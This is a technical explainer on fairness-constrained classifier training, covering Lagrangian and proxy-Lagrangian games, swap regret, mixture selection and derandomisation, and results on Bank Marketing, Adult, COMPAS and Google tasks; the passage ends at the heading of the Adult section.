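Both methods update the model in the same way, raising everyone's score slightly because two applicants who would repay are still below the threshold. The multipliers then move in opposite directions, because the classifier breaks the limit by more than 100 percentage points when measured with the hinge but meets it with 5 points to spare when measured by the count.

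The combined slope changes sign when the multiplier passes two thirds, and the Hinge method's multiplier reaches 0.706 after two rounds. From the third round on, training lowers every score, even though the classifier approves only one applicant in four. The multiplier keeps growing until the hinge average comes down to 0.30, which happens when the intercept has fallen to −2.8.

### Why training may never settle

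The 0-1 method has a different problem on these numbers. Its multiplier falls by 0.005 per round while the intercept rises slowly. After 14 rounds the intercept passes 0.2, the applicant who started at −0.2 is approved, and the positive rate jumps to 50%. The exact violation is now +0.20, so the multiplier rises by 0.02 per round. It takes 26 rounds to push that applicant back below the threshold, and by then the multiplier is 0.95. The multiplier then starts falling again, and the process repeats.

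The multiplier never settles in this example, because it stops moving only if the positive rate is exactly 30%, and four applicants cannot produce that rate. As long as the multiplier does not reach zero, its total change is the step size times the sum of the violations. If a cycle returns it to its starting value, the violations over that cycle therefore average zero. For example, if the rate is always 25% or 50%, it must be 50% in one round out of five to average 30%. A classifier that picks one of the cycle's models at random for each decision would therefore meet the limit on average. Stopping training at an arbitrary round, however, might give a model that approves half the applicants.

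Larger datasets reduce the jumps in the rate, but a non-convex problem can lack a point where the solution and multiplier both settle, even when every function is smooth. An example from Ramirez and colleagues minimises cos x with a limit on sin x. While the multiplier is below 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at the end of x's range that breaks the limit, so the multiplier rises. Above 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at the other end and the multiplier falls, so an ideal optimiser would jump between the two ends forever. With the limit at 0.5, choosing between the ends at random with equal probability meets the limit on average and gives an average cosine of 0.5. This is a lower loss than the 0.866 from the best single x that meets the limit.

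Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan give a two-dimensional example of the same kind. The parameters lie in a rectangle, three linear constraints restrict them to a triangle inside it, and the loss curves downwards in every direction. For any multipliers, the Lagrangian is lowest at a corner of the rectangle, and all four corners lie outside the triangle. A mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose probability distributions instead of single points, exists under much weaker conditions. The theory therefore produces a mixture classifier. The next section covers how to reduce it to a few models or to one.

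Cotter and colleagues plotted the error and constraint violations of a small neural network at each step of training on COMPAS, and both oscillated in this way. They suggest that training may have no pure equilibrium to converge to. The plot is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, since the example with four applicants produces similar swings with a convex loss and a convex hinge.

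### The proxy-Lagrangian

In the 0-1 method, the model player uses hinge constraints and the multiplier player uses exact ones, so one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. Finding a Nash equilibrium in such games is thought to be computationally intractable in general. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan therefore looked for a weaker equilibrium that training can reach and that still supports conclusions about the constrained problem.

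Their formulation, the proxy-Lagrangian, uses two functions. Write g̃ᵢ for the hinge version of constraint i, which must never be below gᵢ:

> Model player minimises: L_θ = λ₀ g₀(θ) + λ₁ g̃₁(θ) + … + λₘ g̃ₘ(θ)
>
> Multiplier player maximises: L_λ = λ₁ g₁(θ) + … + λₘ gₘ(θ)

The weights λ₀ to λₘ are non-negative and sum to one, and λ₀ is the weight on the loss. While the classifier violates a constraint, the multiplier player gains by moving weight from the loss to that constraint. When the classifier strictly satisfies every constraint, the multiplier player's best choice is to put all the weight on the loss, which gives a payoff of zero. λ₀ therefore indicates, as training proceeds, whether the current model is feasible.

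The algorithm, 0-1 swap, stores these weights indirectly, in a square table M with m + 1 rows and columns. Each column sums to one, and all the entries start out equal. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the weights λ that M leaves unchanged, so that Mλ = λ.
2. Draw a batch and take a gradient step on θ that lowers L_θ.
3. Count the positives in the batch to get the exact violations v₁ to vₘ, and set v₀ = 0 for the loss.
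4. Multiply the entry in row j and column i of M by exp(η vⱼ λᵢ), where η is the step size, and rescale each column to sum to one.

With one constraint, M starts with ½ in every entry, and the loss and the constraint each have weight ½. The exact violation for the four applicants is −0.05, so with η = 1, step 3 lowers the constraint's weight from 0.5 to 0.494. Using the hinge violation of 1.025 instead would raise the weight to 0.625.

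### External regret and swap regret

The algorithm uses the table M to control swap regret. Regret measures how much better a player could have done in hindsight. External regret compares the player's total payoff with the payoff from repeating the best single choice in every round. Swap regret compares it with the payoff from moving, for each option i, all the weight the player ever put on i to whichever option j would have been best. Column i of M is the algorithm's current estimate of where that weight should go.

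Swap regret matters because of how the proxy-Lagrangian builds its final mixture, which includes each round's model with a probability proportional to λ₀ in that round. Consider three rounds with two constraints, A and B, in which the multiplier player puts all its weight on one option each time:

| Round | Weight on | Violation of A | Violation of B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
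| 2 | Constraint A | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Constraint B | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The total payoff is 0.10. Staying on A throughout would have earned 0.05, staying on the loss 0, and staying on B −0.10. No fixed choice does better, so the player has no external regret. But only round 1 put weight on the loss, so the final mixture is just round 1's model, which breaks constraint A by 10 points. This mistake shows up as swap regret, because moving the weight from the loss to A would have added 0.10.

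With a single constraint, the weight can go to only two places. A short calculation then shows that swap regret is at most twice the external regret, or zero if the external regret is negative.

The simpler variant, 0-1 ext, does not use the table. It keeps one multiplier per constraint and, in each round, adds the step size times that constraint's exact violation. It holds the multipliers at or above zero and their total below a cap R, as in the worked round above. This controls only external regret. The caption printed with this algorithm mistakenly assigns the exact constraints to the model and the hinge to the multipliers. The pseudocode and the advice to practitioners from Cotter and colleagues assign them correctly.

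They compared the two variants on seven datasets and found no evidence that swap regret is generally worth the extra complexity. The simpler variant usually had slightly smaller violations on test data but slightly more errors. The exception was a Google task with accuracy limits for ten regions, where 0-1 swap did better on both measures. The number of constraints does not explain this exception, because a business-matching task with 19 constraints showed the usual trade-off.

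### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for the proxy-Lagrangian is about the mixture θ̄ that draws each round's model in proportion to λ₀. Let ε_θ be the model player's average external regret per round, ε_λ the multiplier player's average swap regret, and λ̄₀ the average weight on the loss. The theorem has two parts:

> Limits: for every constraint i, the average of gᵢ(θ̄) ≤ ε_λ / λ̄₀
>
> Loss: the average of g₀(θ̄) ≤ [the lowest g₀(θ) among models with every g̃ᵢ(θ) ≤ 0] + (ε_θ + ε_λ) / λ̄₀

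The first line means that the mixture nearly meets the exact constraints on the training data, on average over its models, although individual models may break them badly. The second line means that the mixture's loss is almost as low as that of the best single model that meets the hinge constraints. This guarantee does not extend to the best model that meets the exact constraints, which may have a much lower loss.

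Both bounds are useless if λ̄₀ is close to zero, so the theorem adds a condition that prevents this. If some model meets every hinge constraint with a margin γ, and the loss varies by at most B over all models, then λ̄₀ is at least (γ − ε_θ − ε_λ) / (γ + B). For example, if γ = 0.1, B = 1 and both regrets are 0.001, then λ̄₀ is at least 0.089 and the average violation is at most 1.1 points.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan say this guarantee is no better than what the hinge would give if both players used it. They expected a benefit in practice, because more models meet the exact constraints than meet the hinge versions. They tested linear models on Adult. Among actual high earners, they required the positive rate for women, men, Black people and white people each to be at least 95% of the overall rate. An unconstrained model had a test error of 14.2%, with the rate for Black high earners at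 82% of the overall rate. The hinge mixture, averaged over 100 snapshots from training, raised that to 126%, far above the limit, with an error of 16.3%. The corresponding proxy-Lagrangian mixture reached 94.9%, just short of the limit, and its error was 14.4%, a reduction from the hinge mixture's error that the theorem does not explain.

### When no model meets the hinge version

The previous section showed that if the groups together cover everyone, no classifier can meet the paired-hinge version of parity with a slack below 1. In that case the loss guarantee is vacuous, because it compares the mixture with the best model that meets the hinge constraints, and no such model exists. The condition that keeps λ̄₀ away from zero also fails, because it requires a model that meets those constraints with a margin.

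The same problem affects the Adult test. If the hinge version is never below the true violation, as the theorem requires, then 0.95 times the average of max(0, 1 + f) over all high earners, plus the average of max(0, 1 − f) over the group's high earners, must be at most 1. Averaged over men and women in proportion to their numbers, that sum is at least 1.9 for any model, so no model can meet the limit for both groups. Similar arithmetic shows that no model can satisfy the hinge constraints in any of the three public-data experiments by Cotter and colleagues, on Bank Marketing, Adult and COMPAS. The loss guarantee was therefore vacuous in the experiments that other researchers can most easily repeat. These conclusions follow from the derivation in the previous section, not from the papers.

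The guarantee on the limits still holds in a weaker form. Its proof uses only the exact violations and the multiplier player's swap regret, so it holds whatever surrogate the model player uses, even if the model's steps are poor. The bound then depends on λ̄₀, which nobody can bound in advance but the program can record. If λ̄₀ ends up at 0.3 and the swap regret is 0.003, the average violation is at most 1 percentage point. In practice, it is simpler to count the saved models' positive predictions.

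An intermediate step in the proof also leaves something of the loss guarantee. For any model θ*, whether or not it meets a constraint:

> average of g₀(θ̄) ≤ g₀(θ*) + [ λ̄₁ g̃₁(θ*) + … + λ̄ₘ g̃ₘ(θ*) + ε_θ + ε_λ ] / λ̄₀

The mixture is thus worse than any chosen model by at most a penalty for that model's hinge violations. For parity, this penalty can be too large for the bound to be informative. Suppose half the average weight is on the loss, the rest is split between the groups in proportion to their size, and the slack is 0.02. The penalty is then at least 0.98 for every model. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the mixture will be noticeably better than a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, which meets parity perfectly.

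The Hinge method has a more direct problem when its constraints are impossible to meet. At least one constraint is always violated as measured by the hinge, so the multipliers keep growing and the loss counts for less and less. In the Bank Marketing experiment, which required parity across five age bands covering the whole dataset, the last model from the Hinge method made the same prediction for everyone. Multipliers that keep growing would produce this result, although Cotter and colleagues do not identify the cause.

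### Ideal optimisers and stochastic gradients

The theorem assumes that both regrets are small, and whether training achieves this depends on how the model player chooses θ. Part of the theory assumes an ideal optimiser that can find a model within a small distance ρ of the global minimum of any weighted sum of the loss and the constraints. No such optimiser exists for neural networks. The theory for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of small steps on random batches, requires the loss and the hinge constraints to be convex in θ, as they are for a linear model.

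| Method | Model player | Loss and surrogates | What Cotter and colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian with exact constraints | Ideal optimiser | Any | Limits nearly met; loss close to that of the best model meeting the exact limits |
| 0-1 swap | Ideal optimiser | Any | Limits nearly met; loss close to that of the best model meeting the hinge limits |
| 0-1 swap | Stochastic gradients | Convex | The same, with high probability |
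| 0-1 swap | Stochastic gradients | Non-convex, such as a neural network | Nothing |
| 0-1 ext | Stochastic gradients | Any | Nothing |

The first row has the strongest guarantee but is the least practical. It assumes an ideal optimiser, which can minimise a sum of exact counts directly, without a surrogate or a proxy-Lagrangian. The guarantee also requires the cap R on the multipliers to exceed their average total.

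Where the theory applies, it justifies the method's objective, but its bounds are so loose at realistic training lengths that only experiments can show how closely the method meets the limits. With an ideal optimiser, swap regret after T rounds is at most 2√((m + 1) ln(m + 1) / T), if no violation is larger than 1. For the Adult test, which had four constraints and 5,000 rounds, this bound is 0.08. The version for stochastic gradients gives 0.88 at 95% confidence, and the theorem then divides this by λ̄₀, so the proof allows an average violation of at least 88 percentage points. In the actual run, the group furthest below its limit reached 94.5% of the overall rate on the training data, against the required 95%. The test also used AdaGrad, which adapts its step sizes during training, instead of the fixed steps in the proof.

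For neural networks, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan recommend treating the problem as if it were convex, as most practitioners already do, and running stochastic gradient descent in the hope that some of the models along the way are good. Their second stage, which the next section describes, searches the saved models for the best mixture.

### Reduction to weighted classification

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) uses the same game with exact constraints but gives the model player's task to existing software. When the multipliers are fixed and errors are counted exactly, the Lagrangian is a sum over people, and each person's decision adds a known amount to it. Minimising it is therefore an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples.

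Take the bank's 1,000 applicants, with 400 in group B, and put a multiplier of 0.2 on the limit that B's positive rate may not fall too far below the overall rate. Each mistake adds 1/1,000 to the error rate. Approving someone in A raises the overall rate by 1/1,000, which adds 0.2/1,000 to the Lagrangian. Approving someone in B also raises B's own rate by 1/400, so the net effect is to subtract 0.3/1,000. In units of one ordinary mistake, the weights are:

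| Applicant | Correct decision | Weight on getting it right |
|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | Approve | 0.8 |
| A, would default | Refuse | 1.2 |
| B, would repay | Approve | 1.3 |
| B, would default | Refuse | 0.7 |

Any learning program that accepts weights can train on this table. The outer loop then counts the new classifier's positives, updates the multiplier and calculates new weights. If the multiplier exceeds two thirds, the last weight becomes negative, and the program treats applicants in B who would default as if they should be approved.

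The method works with decision trees and other models that do not train by gradients, but every round requires a complete training run. It also still relies on a surrogate, because most learning programs minimise a smooth loss instead of the weighted count of mistakes. Cotter and colleagues object that assuming an ideal solver for each player avoids the difficulty their own method addresses.

Like the Lagrangian methods, the reduction produces a mixture of classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues also tried training one classifier for each combination of values on a grid of multipliers and keeping the best. Cotter and colleagues report that this single classifier generally did as well on test data as the mixture. The grid becomes impractical as constraints are added, since ten values for each of five multipliers would take 100,000 training runs.

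### Ratios, and limits without multipliers

Some limits on precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct, still fit the weighted-sum form. A floor of 80% on precision in group B requires the number of correct approvals to be at least 0.8 times the number of approvals. In the earlier example, B has 120 approvals, of which 80 are correct, so it is 16 short of the required 96. Cotter and colleagues warn that a small violation of this inequality does not necessarily mean a small shortfall in precision, because the shortfall also depends on the number of approvals. Requiring similar precision in both groups, where it is now 87.5% in A and 66.7% in B, is harder because the difference between two ratios is not a weighted sum of rates.

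*Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium* (2019) handles such cases by adding a third player, which chooses numbers that stand in for the rates and satisfy the ratio limit. The multipliers penalise any mismatch between these numbers and the classifier's actual rates. The model player still minimises only a weighted sum of rates, so it can use a surrogate as before, while the multiplier updates use exact counts. The paper also proves guarantees for a Lagrangian algorithm that is simpler than the one in the earlier theorem and closer to the updates that practitioners prefer.

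*Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter, 2021) avoids multipliers when one threshold controls the limited rate. It treats the threshold, an intercept b, as a function of the other parameters θ, chosen so that a smoothed rate r exactly equals its target. The implicit function theorem gives the slope of this function as −(∂r/∂θ) / (∂r/∂b), so ordinary gradient training can take the moving threshold into account. For example, if a change in θ raises every score by 0.1, b falls by 0.1 and no decision changes.

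This removes the back-and-forth between the two players, but the target applies to the smoothed rate, so the exact rate can still miss it. The slope also becomes unstable where r is nearly flat in b, which happens when the sigmoid is very steep and few scores are near the threshold. A single threshold can fix only one rate, so limits on several groups would need a threshold for each group or a return to multipliers.

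### Software and a benchmark

Cotter and colleagues released their Lagrangian and proxy-Lagrangian code as part of Google's TensorFlow. The code later became a separate library, TensorFlow Constrained Optimization, which now gets little maintenance. Users write a limit in terms of rates, and the library constructs the hinge and exact versions. Fairlearn, an open-source Python package, implements the reduction to weighted classification.

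The main option for PyTorch is Cooper, the library used in the previous section's worked example. A user can supply two measurements of each constraint, a smooth one for the model's gradients and an exact one for the multiplier. 0-1 ext divides the work the same way, but Cooper lets the user choose any surrogate. It also lacks guarantees for neural networks, as 0-1 ext does.

There is still no standard method for training deep networks under fairness constraints, according to *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025). Kliachkin and colleagues built a set of large training tasks with fairness constraints from US Census data, and used it to compare how well three recent algorithms solved the optimisation problem and how much they improved fairness. All three algorithms had already been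 published, but none had a working implementation until Kliachkin and colleagues wrote one. The benchmark is available as a Python package, so other researchers can run new methods on the same tasks.

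## Choosing the final classifier from a training run

The models can switch between meeting and breaking a limit until training ends, so the practitioner needs a rule for turning the models from all T rounds into one classifier. Cotter and colleagues compared four such rules. In the rules' names, "stoch" is short for stochastic, meaning random.

| Rule | Final classifier | Random decisions? |
|---|---|---|
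| Last | The model from the final round | No |
| Best | The single model with the best combination of ranks on loss and largest violation | No |
| T-stoch | A uniform mixture, which draws one of all T models with equal probability for each decision | Yes |
| m-stoch | A reduced mixture of at most m + 1 models for m constraints, with unequal weights | Yes |

T-stoch gives every round's model equal weight, whereas the mixture in the proxy-Lagrangian theorem weights each model by λ₀. T-stoch therefore includes poor models from the start of training, although their share shrinks in a longer run.

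### The linear program behind the reduced mixture

Once training ends, each saved model t has a fixed loss g₀(t) and a fixed violation gᵢ(t) of each constraint, which the program finds by counting decisions on the training set. Only the probabilities p₁ to p_T of drawing each model remain to be chosen:

> minimise over p: p₁ g₀(1) + … + p_T g₀(T)
>
> subject to: p₁ gᵢ(1) + … + p_T gᵢ(T) ≤ ε, for i = 1, …, m
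>
> and: every p_t ≥ 0, with p₁ + … + p_T = 1

The number ε is the largest violation the practitioner will tolerate, ideally zero. The problem is linear in p, so standard software can solve it quickly.

With one constraint, for example, model 1 might have an error of 0.10 and a violation of +0.04, and model 2 an error of 0.14 and a violation of −0.04. If p is the probability of drawing model 1, the mixture's error is 0.14 − 0.04p and its violation is 0.08p − 0.04. Raising p lowers the error, so the program raises p until the violation reaches zero at p = ½, where the error is 0.12. A third model with an error of 0.121 and a violation of 0 would get no weight, because the mixture has a lower error.

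The limit of m + 1 models comes from the geometry of linear programs. If a solution exists, an optimal one lies at a corner of the region that the conditions allow. With T unknown probabilities, at least T conditions hold with equality at a corner. One of these requires the probabilities to sum to one, and at most m are rate constraints. At least T − m − 1 must therefore be conditions of the form p_t ≥ 0, each of which sets one probability to zero. At most m + 1 models then have nonzero probability, and fewer do if some rate constraints hold with strict inequality.

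The program's options include both the uniform mixture and the theorem's weighted mixture. If either one's violation is at most ε, the reduced mixture's training loss is no higher than that mixture's.

### Why many training violations are exactly zero

The zero in the example is typical. If the saved model with the lowest loss violates a constraint, the best feasible mixture must be exactly at the limit of at least one constraint. Otherwise, shifting a little more weight to that model would lower the loss without violating any constraint.

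Cotter and colleagues published results for 21 reduced mixtures, from three training methods on seven datasets. In 14 of them, the largest training violation is exactly 0, which they say is "by design". None of the 63 results from the other three rules has a largest training violation of exactly 0. One of the seven remaining mixtures is from a Google task with accuracy limits for ten regions, where 0-1 swap put all the weight on a single model with a violation of −0.0003.

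Zero violation on the training examples is not evidence that the mixture will meet the limit on new data, because the program fits the weights to counts on those examples and leaves no margin. If model 1's violation is +0.05 on new applicants instead of +0.04, and model 2's is unchanged, the even mixture breaks the limit by half a percentage point.

### Choosing one model by rank

The best rule ranks the saved models once by loss and once by largest violation, with the lowest value first on each list. It then picks the model whose worse rank is smallest, and breaks ties by choosing the lower loss. Here is an example with five models:

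| Model | Error | Largest violation | Rank on error | Rank on violation | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | +0.060 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.104 | +0.050 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.108 | +0.040 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.110 | −0.001 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0.140 | −0.030 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The rule picks C, which breaks the limit by 4 points, even though D meets it with only 0.2 points more error. Ranks do not reflect the size of the differences, and the rule does not take into account whether a violation is above zero. The choice also depends on models that nobody would use, since the rule would pick D if A and B were removed. Because only the largest violation counts, a model that breaks ten constraints can get the same violation rank as one that breaks only one.

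The rule guarantees that no other saved model has both a lower loss and a smaller largest violation, since such a model would rank higher on both lists. Cotter and colleagues tried several rules for balancing the two and found none that was perfect. They also used this rule on validation data to choose the step sizes for training. On their business-matching task, the best model from 0-1 swap broke a constraint by 6.8 points on the training data, so a model labeled "best" may not be feasible. If at least one saved model is feasible, it is simpler to take the feasible model with the lowest loss, which here is D.

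### Objections to random decisions

A mixture may approve one applicant and refuse another with an identical application. The even mixture of models 1 and 2 decides at random, with equal odds, for everyone on whom the two models disagree. With only two possible answers, the models disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Given their error rates, that happens for at least 4% of people (if model 2 repeats all of model 1's mistakes) and at most 24% (if they never make the same mistake).

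Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, list further objections to random classifiers. Such classifiers are harder to test and debug, add complexity to a working system, and can be beaten by repeated attempts. If a spam filter lets a message through 1% of the time at random, a spammer who sends 300 copies has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

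One reply is that people who trust how a lottery works often accept it as fair even if they lose. This reply is more convincing when equally deserving people want a scarce benefit than when someone applies for a loan, because a refused applicant may expect a reason.

Another reply is that random rules can achieve positive rates that no fixed rule can. If everyone in a group has the same recorded details, a fixed rule approves all of them or none, so only a random rule can approve 30%. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that, for some performance measures, random classifiers can systematically outperform fixed ones when a sizeable share of examples have exactly the same probability of being positive.

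### Replacing a mixture with a fixed rule

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta also studied how closely a fixed rule can reproduce a mixture's rates. Let q(x) be the probability that the mixture approves someone with details x. They proved that, on some measure of error, every fixed rule differs from the mixture by at least the share of people with details x times the smaller of q(x) and 1 − q(x). For example, if 20% of a group have the same details and the mixture approves them half the time, the difference is at least 10 percentage points. This lower bound is negligible if no set of details is common.

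The standard conversion, thresholding, approves everyone with q(x) above ½. For a mixture of two models with unequal weights, thresholding returns the model with more weight. If the weights are 0.6 on model 1 and 0.4 on model 2, it returns model 1, which has a 4-point violation.

Hashing keeps the rates much closer. A hash function turns each person's details into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same details. The classifier approves the person if q(x) is at least that number. Applicants with the same details then get the same decision, and over many different applicants the approval rate comes close to the mixture's.

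How closely the hashed rule matches the mixture depends on the size of the group. Suppose an even mixture combines two models that disagree about 20% of a group, and everyone in the group has different details. For a single rate, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta's bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that the hashed rule is within about 1 percentage point of the mixture if the group has 10,000 members, but only within 10 points if it has 100.

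Hashing can still treat very similar people differently. If the models disagree about an applicant, changing one digit of their income may reverse the decision, and a spammer can get new attempts by adding spaces. Giving each cluster of similar people one hash number reduces this problem, but using fewer clusters makes the rates less accurate. A variant called variable binning sorts the people in each cluster by a fixed score and divides them into consecutive bins, one for each model, sized to match the mixture's weights. Most near neighbours then get their decisions from the same model.

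Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta tested these conversions on six datasets. The first task, with 24 constraints, required similar true positive rates for a protected group and for everyone at each of four false positive rates. The mixtures needed only three to five models and violated the constraints much less than the best single models. On law-school training data, thresholding changed the fairness measure by up to 12 points, compared with 1 point for hashing and variable binning. On COMPAS, thresholding changed it by no more than 1 point.

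In the second task, the models predicted numbers, and the constraints required similar distributions of predictions for the protected group and for everyone. Variable binning changed the fairness measure by up to 18 points on test data, and hashing changed it by at most 7. Hashing is therefore safer for preserving rates, though variable binning is better at treating similar people alike. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) examines whether a fixed classifier can do both.

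*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) instead gets a fixed classifier by averaging the multipliers over the run, holding them at those values and training one more model. The paper acknowledges that this may reduce accuracy or mildly break a constraint. For example, with a multiplier of 0.5, model 1's Lagrangian is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, and model 2's is 0.14 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12. Retraining could therefore return either model 1, which breaks the limit by 4 points, or model 2, which meets it with 4 points to spare.

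### When a single late model is nearly feasible

Practitioners often use the last model anyway, with good results. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, proved that this can be justified if the models are flexible enough. If a model minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, its constraint values differ from those of the best feasible function in a larger, convex set by at most a constant times √ν. Here ν measures how closely the available models can approximate any function in that set. All else equal, the bound halves if the models approximate four times as well, and it is looser for constraints that need larger multipliers.

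The theorem requires the loss and the constraints to be smooth and convex in the model's outputs, though not in its parameters. A positive rate is neither smooth nor convex in the outputs, so the theorem does not apply to exact limits on positive rates.

Elenter and colleagues tested a smooth constraint on COMPAS with a small neural network. They limited how much the predicted probabilities could change, on average, when they altered a person's recorded race or gender. After accuracy had settled, the model broke at least one constraint in 85% of the training iterations shown, though not by much. The last model's violations and accuracy were close to those of a random mixture of the saved models. Giving the model more capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

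Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) drop the convexity requirement in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*. They point out that optimal multipliers determine only an average of constraint values, possibly taken over several models, and not the values of any one model. Models 1 and 2 tie at a multiplier of 0.5, and their violations average zero, but each is 4 points from zero. Rahimi and colleagues define a "closure-realization gap" that measures this kind of shortfall for a whole class of models. If the gap is zero, a single deterministic model is enough, given further technical conditions. The gap depends on the whole population, so a practitioner cannot calculate it from a training run.

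Another option is to train with the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation, so that the last model is more likely to be usable. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a penalty coefficient of 1, models 1 and 2 each score 0.12 + 0.04² = 0.1216. The third model, with an error of 0.121 and no violation, now has a lower score than both, whereas minimizing the ordinary Lagrangian would never select it. According to *AL-CoLe* (2025), training on a sequence of such problems produces single models that converge to feasible and optimal solutions.

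Some practitioners already reduce oscillation with a related method, PI control, which adjusts each multiplier according to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that PI control is equivalent to gradient training on the augmented Lagrangian. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025), ordinary multiplier updates also produced feasible models without an extra selection step, although the last model is not necessarily the best. The augmented method adds a penalty coefficient to tune alongside the multipliers, which Rahimi and colleagues warn is prone to numerical problems.

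## What the training, validation and test figures show

The main evidence for updating multipliers with exact rates is an experiment by Cotter and colleagues on seven datasets, three of them public and four belonging to Google. For each dataset, they trained one classifier without limits and produced twelve with limits by combining the three training methods (Hinge, 0-1 swap and 0-1 ext) with the four selection rules.

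| Dataset | Task | Training / validation / test examples | Model | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Will a client take a bank product? | 31,647 / 4,521 / 9,042 | Linear | Parity for five age bands, 2 points of slack |
| Adult | Does a person earn over $50,000? | 34,189 / 4,884 / 9,768 | Linear | Among high earners, the positive rate of women, men, Black people and white people at least 95% of the overall rate |
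| COMPAS | Will a defendant reoffend? | 4,320 / 612 / 1,225 | Neural network, 10 hidden units | Among reoffenders, the positive rate of the same four groups at most 5 points above the overall rate |
| Business Entity Resolution | Do two descriptions refer to the same business? | 11,560 / 3,856 / 3,856 | Neural network, 16 hidden units | Recall of 95% in 16 countries, for chains and for other businesses; accuracy on other businesses at most 10 points below chains |
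| Thresholding | Is a search result worth showing? | 70,874 / 10,125 / 20,250 | Neural network, 32 hidden units | Accuracy of 67% on 1,814 expert-labelled examples |
| Map Intent | Does a query call for a map? | 420,000 / 60,000 / 120,000 | Lattice ensemble | In ten regions, accuracy no lower than the classifier in use |
| Filtering | Should a search result be discarded? | 1,282,532 / 183,219 / 366,440 | Lattice ensemble | In ten regions, at most 5% of the current classifier's correct decisions lost |

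A lattice ensemble is a sum of small, interpolated lookup tables. The two lattice tasks also had thousands of constraints on the model's shape, such as requiring that the score never fall as a certain feature rises. These constraints did not interfere with the rate limits.

Cotter and colleagues fixed the model design and the length of training in advance, at settings that suited the unconstrained problem. They then used validation data to choose the step sizes separately for each of the twelve variants, so the "last" and "best" figures for one method may come from different training runs.

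The tables list one figure per variant, with no repeated runs or error bars, so small differences could easily come from a different random split or starting point. On COMPAS, for example, a gap of 0.65 points in test error amounts to eight people.

### Results on four datasets

The next table compares the unconstrained classifier with two reduced mixtures (the "m-stoch" rows in the original tables), one from the Hinge method and one from 0-1 swap, the method with the theoretical guarantee.

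| Dataset | Classifier | Test error | Training violation | Validation violation | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Unconstrained | 0.0937 | 0.0202 | 0.0220 | 0.0152 |
| | Hinge mixture | 0.0949 | 0 | −0.0008 | −0.0030 |
| | 0-1 swap mixture | 0.0951 | 0 | −0.0005 | 0.0019 |
| Adult | Unconstrained | 0.1428 | 0.0803 | 0.0604 | 0.0555 |
| | Hinge mixture | 0.1442 | 0 | −0.0088 | 0.0025 |
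| | 0-1 swap mixture | 0.1432 | 0.0176 | 0.0023 | 0.0559 |
| COMPAS | Unconstrained | 0.3109 | 0.1151 | 0.2143 | 0.1082 |
| | Hinge mixture | 0.3676 | 0 | 0.0395 | 0.0284 |
| | 0-1 swap mixture | 0.3174 | 0.0004 | 0.0851 | 0.0111 |
| Business Entity Resolution | Unconstrained | 0.1520 | 0.1727 | 0.2172 | 0.2357 |
| | Hinge mixture | 0.2535 | 0 | 0.0341 | 0.0282 |
| | 0-1 swap mixture | 0.1983 | 0 | 0.0745 | 0.0898 |

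Constrained training reduced the test violation in seven of the eight comparisons with the unconstrained classifier, often by a lot. But only one of the eight mixtures, the Hinge mixture on Bank Marketing, met every limit on the test set.

### Bank Marketing: parity between age bands

Bank Marketing is the only one of the seven tasks that limits the positive rates of whole groups, regardless of label. The constraint as printed requires each age band's positive rate to be at most the overall rate minus 0.02. No classifier can satisfy this, because the five bands cover everyone and their rates cannot all be below the overall rate.

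The limit used in the experiments was different from the printed one. The last model from the Hinge method marks every client negative, so all its positive rates are zero. Under the printed constraint its violation would be +0.02, but the recorded figure is −0.02 on all three sets. The slack must therefore have loosened the limit instead of tightening it. The limit was either a ceiling 2 points above the overall positive rate or a floor 2 points below it, since the all-negative model would score −0.02 under both.

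The all-negative model has the lowest violation of all the classifiers tested on this dataset and the highest test error, 11.4%, which is the share of test clients who took the product. The unconstrained classifier's error is 9.4%, only 2 points lower, so a training method loses little accuracy by predicting the same class for everyone. The Hinge method's uniform mixture has nearly the same figures as the all-negative model (an error of 11.2% and a violation of −0.0179), which suggests that much of that training run also produced models that were close to all-negative. The Hinge method did produce usable models, since its reduced mixture has an error of 9.5%.

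All twelve constrained classifiers met the limit on validation data, and eleven met it on test data. The exception, the 0-1 swap mixture, missed it by 0.2 points. The best single model from 0-1 swap met the limit with a test error of 9.32%, against 9.37% without limits, a difference of about five clients. Enforcing parity therefore did not measurably increase error here. This was also an easy case, because the unconstrained classifier broke the limit by only 1.5 points on the test set and each age band had about 6,300 training examples.

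### Adult: a small group and a failed transfer

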